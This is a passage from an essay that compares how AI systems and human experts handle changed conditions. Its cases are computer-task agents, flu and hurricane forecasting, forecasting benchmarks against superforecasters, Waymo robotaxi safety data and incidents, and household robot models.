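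Telling the agents what had changed restored 71.7% of the lost performance on average. Much of the difficulty was therefore in working out what had changed, which takes reasoning as well as knowledge of computers. When Singh and colleagues let GPT-5.4-mini reason longer, its success rate on the changed tasks rose from 41.5% to 61.9%. The model had no more experience than before, so the extra reasoning made up for some of the experience it lacked. The effect was weaker for Kimi-2.6, which did slightly worse at its highest reasoning setting than at a medium one.

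Singh and colleagues report no tests of people. A professional server administrator would probably recognise the encoding problem within minutes, having met it before. Most other people could not do even the original task, so a useful comparison would test experienced administrators and record both whether they succeeded and how long they took.

The seven models are also no longer the strongest. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that newer OpenAI models had mastered a hardened simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in. That result is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI fails whenever nobody has prepared a path for it.

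### Training on changes

If agents cope badly with change because they have seen too little of it, practice should help. Singh and colleagues tested this with Qwen3-8B, a small open model, which they first trained by trial and error on 8,000 ordinary tasks. Its success rate rose from 36.3% to 56.9% on the original tasks but only from 7.1% to 11.1% on changed tasks, so the gap widened from 29.2 to 45.8 percentage points.

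They then trained another copy on 4,000 of the ordinary tasks and a changed version of each, again 8,000 in total. This copy had not seen any of the test tasks before, and it succeeded on 59.8% of the original ones and 29.5% of the changed ones. The amount of practice was the same, so the variety of conditions made the difference, as the variety of training pictures did for CLIP. The result also supports Zhang and colleagues' case for training agents in environments with different rules.

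The improvement may be narrower than it looks. GPT-5.5 designed the changes for both training and testing, so the model could have learned what kinds of changes to expect. On changed tasks from a different collection, the same training raised success only from 2.7% to 5.0%. But that collection was much harder for such a small model, so the low score doesn't show whether the new skill failed to carry over or the tasks were too hard.

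Singh and colleagues also had the model label each action as carrying out the task, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. Training with these labels raised success on changed tasks to 37.9%. But when they gave extra reward for diagnosing a failure and then trying new fixes, success fell to 25.1%. The model now followed 88% of its failures with a diagnosis or a revision, up from 32%, but 41% of its commands failed, up from 17%.

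## Forecasting flu, storms and world events

A forecaster has to answer before seeing the outcome, whereas an agent whose command fails can inspect the file and try again. Every forecast therefore assumes that something about the past will continue. This assumption is safer for storms than for flu, because the physics of the atmosphere stays the same from one hurricane season to the next, while flu viruses and the habits of the people who catch them change.

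### Google Flu Trends

In 2008 Google announced a way to estimate flu levels in the United States from people's searches. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) publishes the official figures, which give the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, only after each week is over. Sick people often look up their symptoms straight away, so Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

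According to Behavioral Scientist, the engineers started with 50 million search terms, tried 450 million algorithms and chose the one that best matched the official record. It used 45 terms, which Google kept secret. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, add that the algorithm was a weighted sum fitted to data from 2003 to 2007. Over the following year, its estimates had a correlation of 0.97 with the official figures. That doesn't show the estimates were close to those figures, because correlation measures only whether two series rise and fall together. Guesses of 2, 3, 4 and 5 correlate perfectly with true values of 12, 13, 14 and 15, although each guess is 10 too low.

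Swine flu broke out in March 2009 and peaked in October. Google Flu Trends had learned from years in which flu was common in winter and rare in summer, so it missed the outbreak. In response, Google's engineers increased the number of search terms it used to about 160. Between August 2011 and September 2013, the new version overestimated flu in 100 of 108 weeks, sometimes by more than half. One likely reason is that people who had seen flu in the news were searching out of curiosity, and the system could not distinguish their searches from those of people who were ill. Google revised it again in 2013 and 2014, then shut it down in 2015.

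In the notation used earlier, *x* is the number of searches and *y* is the amount of illness. News coverage changed P(y | x), because a given number of searches now corresponded to fewer sick people. Adding search terms could not fix that while the weights still came from older data.

### A rule that uses one number

Katsikopoulos and colleagues, who include Gigerenzer, compared Google Flu Trends with what they call the recency heuristic. It predicts that this week's share of flu visits will equal last week's official figure:

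pₜ = oₜ₋₁.

If 3% of doctor visits last week were for flu, the prediction for this week is 3%.

The comparison covered every week for which Google's estimates exist, from March 2007 to August 2015. On average, the rule was off by 0.20 percentage points and Google Flu Trends by 0.38. Flu made up about 1.8% of visits, so predicting zero every week would have given an error of about 1.8 points. These results use the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. With the figures as first released, the rule was still more accurate, with an error of 0.27 against Google's 0.42. But the comparison doesn't account for speed. The rule can't be applied until the CDC's report comes out on Friday, whereas Google updated its estimate every day.

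In *Commentary on "Transparent modelling of influenza incidence"*, the economist Jennifer Castle (2021) explains why the rule did well. When a quantity's average suddenly shifts, a model built around the old average is wrong by about the size of the shift every week until someone rebuilds it. The rule makes that error only once, because the next week it starts from the new level. If flu jumps from 2% of visits to 5% and stays there, the old model is 3 points too low every week, but the rule is 3 points too low for only one week.

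Castle concludes that the rule succeeded because it adapts, not because it is simple. The rule does badly when an epidemic is growing exponentially. If cases double every week, last week's figure is always half the current one. Castle also argues that complex models can be made to adapt, and cites evidence that searches for "cough" and "high fever" do help predict flu.

Gigerenzer uses this case to support his stable-world principle, and it does show that a large stock of old data can be worse than one recent figure. But it is poor evidence for human judgement, because the rule is an algorithm. A regression that a computer refitted weekly to the same recent figures did as well as the rule overall, and slightly better on the first-release data (0.24 against 0.27).

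Human insight may have produced the rule, but that gives people no lasting advantage if they can easily pass the insight on to computers. Psychologists have noted since 1838 that recent experiences come to mind most easily, and people seem to rely on them mainly when the distant past has become a bad guide. The human skill would then lie in knowing when to use the rule. The choice of rule matters, because one that copied the figure from the same time last year had an error of 0.73 points, nearly twice Google's. But in a reply to their critics, Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022) present their rule as "psychological AI", the use of insights about human decisions to make computers smart.

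Google Flu Trends also could not check the news for reports of a new virus. Current forecasting systems search the news before they answer, so its failure is weak evidence about how well they work.

### Storms

A hurricane forecast depends on physical laws that do not change. Let *x* be the state of the atmosphere today and *y* the position of a storm in three days. These laws keep P(y | x) the same for every storm, even though no two storms start from the same *x*. The winds around a hurricane largely steer it, and weather archives cover winds of every kind, on days with and without hurricanes. A model can therefore learn much of what it needs from ordinary weather.

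Conventional weather models calculate the physics step by step on supercomputers. Google DeepMind's model is a neural network that, as TechSpot explains, has learned patterns from decades of archived weather data and produces a forecast in minutes. According to Google DeepMind's *AI model achieves breakthrough in forecasting cyclones* (2026), it can give an extra day of warning, since its three-day forecasts are on average about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts.

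The human benchmark is the official forecast of the US National Hurricane Center, whose forecasters study many computer models before issuing it. In 2025 they began using DeepMind's model. The Weather Network's *This AI weather model helped predict 2025's huge hurricanes* reports that the center's review that year found the model "beat the official forecast" in the eastern Pacific two to five days ahead.

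Lowry (2026), in *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition*, reports that in 2026 the model still predicted storms' paths better than the official forecasts in both the Atlantic and the Pacific. Up to 6 September, its lead was as much as 30% for forecasts five days ahead, and it roughly matched the center's forecasts of storm strength. The Atlantic had no hurricane until October that year, so the Atlantic comparison covers only storms below hurricane strength.

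That first hurricane was Isaias, which came ashore near Destin, Florida. Conventional models at first predicted landfall much further west, in southeastern Louisiana. *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (Meszaros, 2026) reports that DeepMind's model predicted the western Florida Panhandle from the start. One storm is weak evidence, but this result fits the record of two seasons. Other AI models vary in quality (Lowry, 2026, *New Post-Isaias Analyses Show Not All AI Models are Created Equal*), so training on old weather does not guarantee a good forecast.

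The center's forecasters could see DeepMind's forecast along with all the others, and could have matched its accuracy by copying it. Their forecasts of storm paths were less accurate than the model's, which suggests that departing from it made them worse on average. Their experience may still help them decide how to warn the public, which these scores do not measure.

Meteorologists use a version of the recency rule as a baseline that any useful model has to beat. It assumes that a storm will keep to its present course and behave as past storms did. A similar rule beat Google's system on flu, but a good model easily beats such a rule when the laws are fixed and the records are long.

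Some weather is hard to predict even though the laws of physics are stable. Rapid intensification, when a storm's winds strengthen by at least 35 mph within 24 hours, is harder to forecast than the storm's path. Google DeepMind's *How WeatherNext helped the National Hurricane Center* presents Hurricane Melissa, which hit Jamaica in 2025 at the highest category, as a success for early forecasting, although companies tend to pick their best cases. Warmer seas could also produce storms outside the range of past records. The physics would be the same, but a model that had learned patterns instead of equations might forecast those storms poorly.

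The hurricane results favour Simon's reply to Landgrebe and Smith that an approximate model can be good enough for coping. An imperfect forecast can still help a mayor decide when to evacuate a town, and the AI's forecasts are better than the experts'.

Unlike storms, people can also react to a forecast. If a flu warning persuades people to stay at home, fewer may fall ill and the forecast may prove too high. In *On big data models for infectious disease forecasting*, Ben Taieb and Taylor list this "prophet dilemma" among the difficulties of predicting disease. Reactions can also make forecasts of wars, elections and interest rates wrong.

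### Asking about the future

An AI tested on past events may have seen the answers in its training data, as has happened with other benchmarks, or may find them through a web search. *AI forecasting in 2026* notes that papers claiming AI had matched the best human forecasters relied on questions whose answers were already known.

ForecastBench, run by the nonprofit Forecasting Research Institute, avoids this by asking only about events that have not happened yet. Half of its questions are "market questions", taken from forecasting sites and prediction markets, where people trade on what will happen. An example is whether Messi will score more goals than Ronaldo at the World Cup. The other half are "dataset questions", which software generates from regularly updated data such as share prices.

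The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question it is

B = (p − o)²,

where *p* is the forecast probability and *o* is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a forecaster gives an 80% chance that a central bank will cut interest rates. If it does, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04, and if it doesn't, the score is (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. A forecaster's overall score is the average over many questions.

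Exaggerating does not pay. If an event really has a 70% chance, a forecaster who says 70% can expect a score of

0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21,

while one who says 100% can expect 0.30.

ForecastBench adjusts scores for question difficulty because people and machines have answered different questions. It then converts each adjusted score, B, to an index, (1 − √B) × 100. A perfect forecaster gets 100, and one who always says 50% gets about 50.

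### How AI compares with the public and the experts

The experts in these comparisons are mostly superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events. In 2024 expert forecasters clearly beat the best language model on ForecastBench. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (Lu, 2025) found that the best models had better Brier scores than the human crowd on 464 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, but were still well behind superforecasters. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post *How well can large language models predict the future?* pointed out that by October 2025 most leading models that could use tools were also beating the public's median forecast on ForecastBench. The post quotes the statistician Nate Silver, who expected AI to take 10 to 15 years to match the top human forecasters, and the economist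 Tyler Cowen, who expected it to take one or two.

Cowen's looks much better so far. In April 2026 superforecasters still led on market questions, with a Brier score of about 0.039 against 0.059 for the best AI, according to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026). In July the Forecasting Research Institute announced that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters overall. Its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* adds that the top system, Cassi AI's, had moved ahead of superforecasters on market questions. On dataset questions, 17 AI entries ranked above them in preliminary results.

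However, the superforecasters made their predictions in July 2024, and the institute uses statistics to compare those predictions with AI forecasts on later questions. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the superforecasters worked largely alone and barely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally work in teams and revise often. Good Judgment has an obvious interest in the matter, but the objection is fair. The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

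On market questions, ForecastBench showed both people and machines the current market price. In the pseudonymous analysis *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that repeating this price would give an index of about 70.9. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than repeating the price, and none did demonstrably better once Dominus allowed for the number of tests.

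On market questions, the benchmark's own basic models scored 51.5 without the market price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. Most of their accuracy on these questions therefore came from a price that other forecasters had set. The superforecasters also used the price, and one wrote that a price of 36% seemed "about right". But on their 57 market questions with known answers, their Brier score was 0.083 against the market's 0.100 (lower is better), so their own judgment seems to have improved on the price.

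### Is the human edge shrinking?

Metaculus runs tournaments that avoid the problem of old human forecasts. A team of ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI bots answer the same new questions, and the bots cannot see the professionals' answers. Metaculus uses its own scoring rule, on which zero is a draw and a negative score means the professionals won. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores so far:

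| Tournament | Bot team's score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

The human lead grew from 2024 to mid-2025, then almost disappeared by spring 2026. The summer gap is so small that two equally good teams would show one at least as large over 90% of the time. Individual professionals still did well in the summer, taking the top four places and six of the top ten, but they had taken nine of the top ten in the spring.

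In the spring the bots did better than the professionals on numerical questions and worse on yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions. Metaculus warns that these samples were small, with only nine multiple-choice questions. The bots' advantage on numerical questions would fit the superforecasters' view, reported in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, that questions about weather, sport and finance favour AI because it has better access to data.

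In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026), a forecaster who also works with an AI forecasting company, still thinks that people have a better feel than bots for how things tend to go, which they get from life experience. But he now thinks that forecasters often rely on this feel in place of research they don't have time to do. An AI system can do research in half an hour that would take him a week. One bot read Ethiopian election results in Amharic to research a question. If he is right, accumulated learning still gives people better judgement, but a machine can often make up for weaker judgement by doing more research.

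People may keep an edge in recognising when the market is wrong. *Not So Fast* describes a Financial Times test on American interest-rate decisions in which an AI system only matched the market, and relied heavily on market prices. Before the September 2025 rate cut, superforecasters put its probability at 100%, while the AI system at one point put it below 90%. However, a 90% forecast for an event that happens incurs a Brier penalty of only 0.01. When Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in 2023, market prices shifted towards no further rate rises. Superforecasters barely changed their forecasts, and they were right. The recency rule would have failed here because the latest price was an overreaction. A seller chose these examples, but they show a skill that the flu study did not test, that of knowing when the newest figure is misleading.

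AI also has more trouble with conditional questions, such as what would happen to the economy if a particular party won an election. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems did significantly worse on them about a year earlier. Experts he spoke to thought AI was still behind top superforecasters on these questions but would improve gradually.

AI progress is changing pace so fast that the past is a poor guide to it, and Alexander writes that the best human and AI forecasters underestimate it every year. In summer 2026 they gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous math problems, before the end of the year. AI solved one in November. A single surprise does not refute a 5% forecast, since one in twenty such events should happen, but repeated errors in the same direction are harder to put down to chance. If accumulated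 learning protected people when past patterns stop holding, human forecasters should have done better than AI on these questions, and there is no sign that they did.

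## Driverless cars on public roads

A driverless car also makes forecasts, but only for the next few seconds, and mostly about what people will do. Those people react to the car in countless ways, so a public road is an open environment. Landgrebe and Smith gave a street in downtown San Francisco as their example of a place where a machine could not cope.

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, now carries passengers around San Francisco with nobody in the driver's seat. According to Waymo's safety data, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026, including 82.4 million in the San Francisco Bay Area.

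### How the car drives

The car's software first works out what is nearby, using cameras for colours and signs, radar for speeds, and lidar (a laser scanner) for distances. It combines these readings with high-resolution maps, as *Power outage paralyzes Waymo robotaxis when traffic lights go out* explains, so it has a record of the streets before the car reaches them. It then predicts where each person and vehicle will go, chooses a path that leaves room for error, and keeps revising both as new measurements come in.

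The cars' recordings also let engineers replay real situations in simulation and change the details. Waymo's engineers reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one driver with their software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of crashes when it replaced the other driver. But a simulation contains only what someone has put into it, so it is a weak test of how the software handles surprises.

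In some unusual situations, the car can request information or advice from a remote human assistant while the software keeps control. Waymo's safety record is therefore partly due to human knowledge.

### Crashes compared with human drivers

Waymo compares its crashes with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars were in 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 where human drivers would have had about 58. They were in 82% fewer crashes that caused any injury, or about 183 instead of 1,024. These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. The main types of injury crash were:

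| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at junctions | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| With a motorcycle | 43 | 8 |

Waymo's advantage was smallest in rear-end crashes, which made up almost half of its injury crashes. A car can do little to avoid being hit from behind, although unnecessary braking would make such crashes more likely.

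The human figures come from police crash reports and official estimates of miles driven. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) uses the same method. Waymo's researchers use data from the counties where its cars operate and give more weight to the districts where the cars drive most, because busy districts have more crashes per mile. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because people fail to report about 32% of these to the police. Without this correction, Waymo would still have had about three quarters fewer injury crashes than the human figure.

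### Is the human benchmark fair?

Waymo acknowledges several gaps in the comparison. It leaves out freeways, where the cars have driven too few miles to compare, and none of the cities gets much snow. The benchmark also doesn't adjust for time of day, although crashes are more common late at night. If robotaxis do more late-night driving than other cars, adjusting for it would make Waymo look better.

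Waymo's cars are also newer than most, and new cars have better safety features. The insurer Swiss Re, working with Waymo, examined claims from 25 million miles of driving. Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, so the age of the cars explains little of the difference.

Drunk and distracted drivers are a bigger problem for a report on human skill, because their crashes don't show what an experienced driver can do. Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive, so Waymo can't calculate a crash rate for them. But we can make a rough estimate that favors human drivers. If we assume that impaired or inattentive drivers caused half of the human crashes, and remove those crashes but keep all the miles, the expected number of serious crashes falls from 58 to 29. Waymo's 3 is still about 90% lower. For crashes with any injury,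 Waymo's total would be about 64% lower.

Waymo stands to gain from these results, but it has to report such crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety regulator, and other researchers can download the data and repeat the calculations. Its cars have still driven too few miles for a reliable comparison of deaths alone. On the city streets where it operates, though, Waymo easily meets Rapaport's standard that a driverless car should have fewer serious accidents than people do.

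Driverless cars can have a low crash rate and still handle rare events badly. For example, a car that stops in front of an ambulance may do great harm without hitting anything.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco, Fortune (2025) reported. Traffic lights went dark across about a third of the city. Waymo had about 1,000 cars there, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and many stopped in the road.

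The software was already correctly programmed to treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the company's cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. Sometimes, however, a car sent a request for a remote assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo had introduced these checks as a precaution when it had fewer cars, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. As the blackout continued into the evening, requests arrived faster than the assistants could answer them.

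At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo said it employed 70 remote operators for about 3,000 cars nationwide, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). If each operator could answer one question a minute, 60 questions a minute would cause little delay. At 100 questions a minute, the queue would grow by 30 a minute, so after ten minutes 300 cars would be waiting and a new question would take more than four minutes to reach an operator. The stopped cars would also block other cars, including other robotaxis.

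Wang (2026) reported in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* that city officials cited nearly 1,600 stops of at least two minutes. The city's transport authority, SFCTA, says stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, one of them the substation fire. An emergency dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold with Waymo's hotline.

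Most human drivers would have coped better with the dark lights. Even those who have forgotten the rule can take turns by watching and waving to each other. After a few dark junctions, they would also realise that the power was out across the area and expect the next junction to be dark too. Waymo's cars had the rule but apparently made too little use of this wider context. Waymo responded by sending the whole fleet information about regional power cuts so that the cars would cross dark junctions more decisively. It also changed its staffing and emergency procedures.

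The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, suggested that a poor system for ranking and assigning requests could have made the delays worse than a shortage of assistants alone would have. He also called on Waymo to be much more open about its failures. At the hearing, the company declined to say how long its disabled cars had obstructed traffic. The engineer Philip Koopman, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". More information for the cars should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could also damage roads and cut off communications.

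### Stopped school buses

American drivers generally have to stop when a school bus flashes its red lights and extends its stop arm, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a Waymo car slowed to 5 mph for a bus, then drove on before the arm had retracted. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* links the fault to software that Waymo released on 20 August and replaced on 5 November.

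In December Waymo formally recalled 3,067 cars for a software update. It had already installed the update by then, but the school-bus violations continued. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that schools recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. In one, a car stopped briefly and then moved off while a student was crossing. NHTSA said in November 2026 that most of the incidents had happened after the update, and opened an inquiry into whether the update had worked. Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citations since March, according to St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*.

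The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes one of the later violations, which happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. It sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past. Four human drivers had already passed the bus, and a fifth passed it after the Waymo.

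Human drivers learn this rule before getting a licence, but five of them broke it anyway. The car stopped correctly until the remote assistant gave it bad advice. The assistant was in Michigan, where drivers also have to stop for school buses, so unfamiliarity with the rule is an unlikely explanation. Other violations may have had different causes. The schools' counts are not enough to tell whether Waymo's cars break the rule more often than people do, because that also depends on how many stopped buses each group encountered.

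### Floodwater and closed freeways

On 20 April 2026 heavy rain flooded a 40 mph road in San Antonio, Texas. An empty Waymo car detected the water, slowed down and drove into it. The flood carried the car into Salado Creek, as Texas Public Radio's *Waymo recalls almost 3,800 robotaxis after flooding incident in San Antonio* (2026) reports. Two flash flood warnings covered the area that day, according to FOX Weather's *Waymo recalls more than 3,500 self-driving cars after defect*.

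The car's sensors had detected the hazard, so the fault lay in how the software responded. According to recall documents quoted in ABC7 News' *Waymo recalls over 3,500 vehicles after robotaxi entered flooded Texas road* (2026), on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" for a lane that might be impassable. Stopping on a fast road is also dangerous, which may be why the software kept the car moving.

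Many people would have turned back from the floodwater. They have felt how hard moving water pushes and know that a muddy surface hides the depth, and local people often know which roads flood first. Experience gives drivers the knowledge they need here, but plenty still go into floodwater, which is why American forecasters have the slogan "Turn around, don't drown".

NHTSA (2026) reported that Waymo first responded by restricting the cars in bad weather and updating their maps. Hawkins (2026), in *The 5 Most Concerning Incidents Involving Waymo Vehicles*, adds that the company removed many of the most flood-prone roads from its service while it worked on a permanent fix. This is sensible, but it lowers the risk by keeping the cars away from the hazard, without any learning.

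Humans had a clearer advantage on freeways. In Phoenix, one Waymo car on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035*. Waymo restricted freeway driving there while it worked on the problem. Roads & Bridges' *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* reports that seven more incidents followed in the San Francisco Bay Area in May, and that the company stopped using freeways altogether on 19 May.

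The recall notice, quoted in InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*, gives two possible causes: the software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and it sometimes gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. On 16 June Waymo began installing software meant to detect and avoid such zones, according to *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026).

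Any sober, attentive driver can read a sign saying that a ramp is closed. People can also cope with a missing or fallen sign, because they know what cones, barriers and parked diggers are for. Someone who had never seen that layout would still understand that workers might be standing in the road. In this case the software lacked knowledge that nearly every adult has, even after many millions of miles of driving on city streets.

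### A child outside a school

The most serious incidents involve people on foot. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) describes how a Waymo car hit a nine-year-old girl near a primary school in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026. She had got out of a car in a queue and run into the road from between two vehicles. The Waymo was going at 17 mph and braked before it hit her, and she had minor injuries.

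This comes close to Landgrebe and Smith's example of a child running after a ball. EVMagz reports Waymo's claim that, according to its safety model, a human driver would probably have hit her at about 14 mph. That figure is useful only alongside the speed at which the Waymo hit her, and it may not account for a good driver slowing down earlier. A parent who knows what happens outside a school in the morning might have passed the queue at 10 mph, expecting a child to appear. The speed limit there was 25 mph, so many other drivers would have been going faster than the Waymo.

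In August 2026 a pedestrian died in Dallas after another vehicle threw them into the path of a Waymo car. Alvarez (2026), in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*, reports that the empty robotaxi had slowed down. Experience probably would not have helped a human driver in the same situation.

### One update for every car

When a human driver learns how to handle traffic lights that have lost power, other drivers do not improve. Waymo can send a correction for that situation to its whole fleet, and a new car starts with every correction the older cars have. This is a great advantage when engineers have found the right correction.

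The school-bus case shows the opposite risk. The fault was in a software release, so the company distributed it the same way it distributes improvements. Thousands of human drivers would not all start misjudging school buses in the same week. The repair reached every car within months of the first incident but apparently did not solve the whole problem, and delivering a fix quickly does little good unless someone has correctly diagnosed the fault.

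Shared software also makes mistakes happen together. Suppose 1,000 human drivers each independently have a 1% chance of freezing at a dark junction. About ten will get stuck, and traffic can usually get round them. If 1,000 identical cars instead have a 1% chance of all freezing at once, the average is still ten, but one time in a hundred, all 1,000 block the streets. A crash rate per mile does not capture this difference. Waymo's cars don't behave quite so uniformly, because each sees a different street, but the blackout was closer to the second case than to the first.

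Claims Journal cites reports from October 2026 that Waymo plans to expand from about 4,000 cars to 20,000. If the software still needs human advice as often, the larger fleet will send five times as many requests for it in the next blackout.

### What it takes to enter a new city

A driver from Phoenix can fly to Atlanta, rent a car and drive it that afternoon, but Waymo has to prepare before it opens in a new city. People first drive cars fitted with sensors through the streets to map the lanes, kerbs and signals. The software then drives with a trained person at the wheel while engineers look for local problems. The company usually tests the cars without a driver before it opens the service to the public.

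Waymo started as a Google project in 2009, and at the end of 2025 it offered rides in only five American cities (SiliconANGLE, 2025). It then planned to launch in more than 20 cities in 2026, including London and Tokyo (The American Bazaar, *Waymo recalls nearly 4000 robotaxis over risk of entering highway construction zones*, 2026). This suggests that each city now takes less time, but not necessarily less work, because a company with more money and staff can prepare many cities at once. The hours of mapping and supervised driving per city would show whether the work has decreased.

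The crash data suggest that Waymo's cars do not go through a dangerous learning period in each new place, at least by the time they carry passengers. In Atlanta, the newest of the five areas in Waymo's comparison, the cars drove 8.6 million miles and had 0.81 injury crashes per million miles, against 0.67 overall and a human benchmark of 6.44. The rate in Austin, another fairly new city, was the lowest of the five, at 0.52.

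Waymo also had no crashes with serious injuries in Atlanta, which CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026) presents as part of a "stunning" update. This is weaker evidence. At the human rate of 0.22 per million miles, one would expect

0.22 × 8.6 ≈ 1.9

such crashes. If they happen independently, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have none about 15% of the time.

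Waymo's cars have also encountered new hazards in new places. The flood was in San Antonio, which was not one of the five cities of 2025, and the construction-zone failures were on freeways, where Waymo had little experience. This supports Goldberg, since the software did worst in conditions it had rarely encountered. But the construction-zone failures also show that people can apply much more of what they have learned to a new kind of road than the software can.

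London and Tokyo will be a harder test for Waymo because people drive on the left in both cities. An American visitor has to relearn where to look at every junction, and usually manages it within a few days, with some frightening moments. Waymo can relearn in simulation and with a trained person at the wheel, so it can make its early mistakes without passengers on board.

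## Household robots in homes they have never seen

A household robot needs more precision than a driverless car because it has to handle objects all day rather than avoid touching them. In *Where Autonomy Works*, a review for Epoch AI, Rivière and Denain (2026) point out that a robot can be 10 cm off when crossing a room but not when picking up a glass.

### Why homes are hard

A factory owner can arrange a building around its robots so that every part arrives in the same place and the same way up, but people don't usually redesign their kitchens for a robot. Every home has different things in different places, and the people who live there keep changing them. They move things, buy new pans and leave the dishwasher half full.

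Many household objects also have no fixed shape. A T-shirt looks different every time someone drops it on the floor, so a robot has to find the sleeves again before it can fold it.

*π0.5* (2025), a post by Physical Intelligence, a company that makes AI models for many kinds of robot, explains that a new home tests both physical skill and common sense. A robot has to pick up a spoon by its handle and a plate by its edge, even from a pile of dirty dishes. It also has to know that dirty clothes go in the laundry basket, not on the bed.

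In the notation used earlier, a new home mostly changes P(x), because the plates look different but the edge is still the right place to hold them. P(y | x) also changes a little, because each family keeps its mugs in a different cupboard. A guest who helps with the washing-up already knows how to hold the plates but also has to ask where the mugs go.

### From web pictures to joint movements

Physical Intelligence, Google DeepMind and the robot maker Figure all use vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into robot movements. These are a kind of foundation model, which developers train on broad data and then use for many tasks.

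Training starts with a vision-language model that has learned from pictures and text on the web. It can recognise a sponge and describe what people do with one, but it can't move an arm. Engineers therefore add recordings of robots doing chores. A person steers the robot by teleoperation while a computer stores the camera images, joint angles and the person's commands. Other workers label each part with a short description, such as "pick up the plate".

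The engineers convert the recorded movements into tokens so the model can learn to predict the next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word. In a second stage, they add a smaller network that produces smooth motor commands fast enough for a moving robot.

When the robot is working, the model chooses a step and then a movement. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, the paper behind the company's post, write this roughly as

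P(s, a | o, i) = P(s | o, i) · P(a | o, s).

Here *o* stands for the current camera images and joint positions, *i* for the instruction, *s* for the next step in words, and *a* for a short burst of movement. If someone asks the robot to clean the bedroom, the model might first produce the words "pick up the pillow" and then one second of movement, divided into 50 parts. Each part sets at least 18 values for the arms, grippers, wheels and torso, so one second of movement takes at least 50 × 18 = 900 numbers.

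The instruction does not appear in the last term, so it affects the movement only through the chosen step. Because choosing a step is separate from producing the movement, web pictures can help the model choose a sensible step, and recordings of a very different robot can help it with the movement.

### Testing π0.5 in new homes

Black and colleagues used about 400 hours of recordings of wheeled, two-armed robots doing chores in about 100 homes. One operator could record that much in ten weeks of full-time work. But 97.6% of the examples in the first stage of training came from other sources, including fixed robot arms in other homes, robots in laboratories, and pictures from the web.

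The team then tested the robots in three homes that were not in the training data. The robots consistently put dishes in the sink, things in a drawer and clothes in a laundry basket, working out the steps themselves from a short instruction. The score was the share of steps completed, so putting half the dishes in the sink earned about 50%, though an owner would probably rate that lower.

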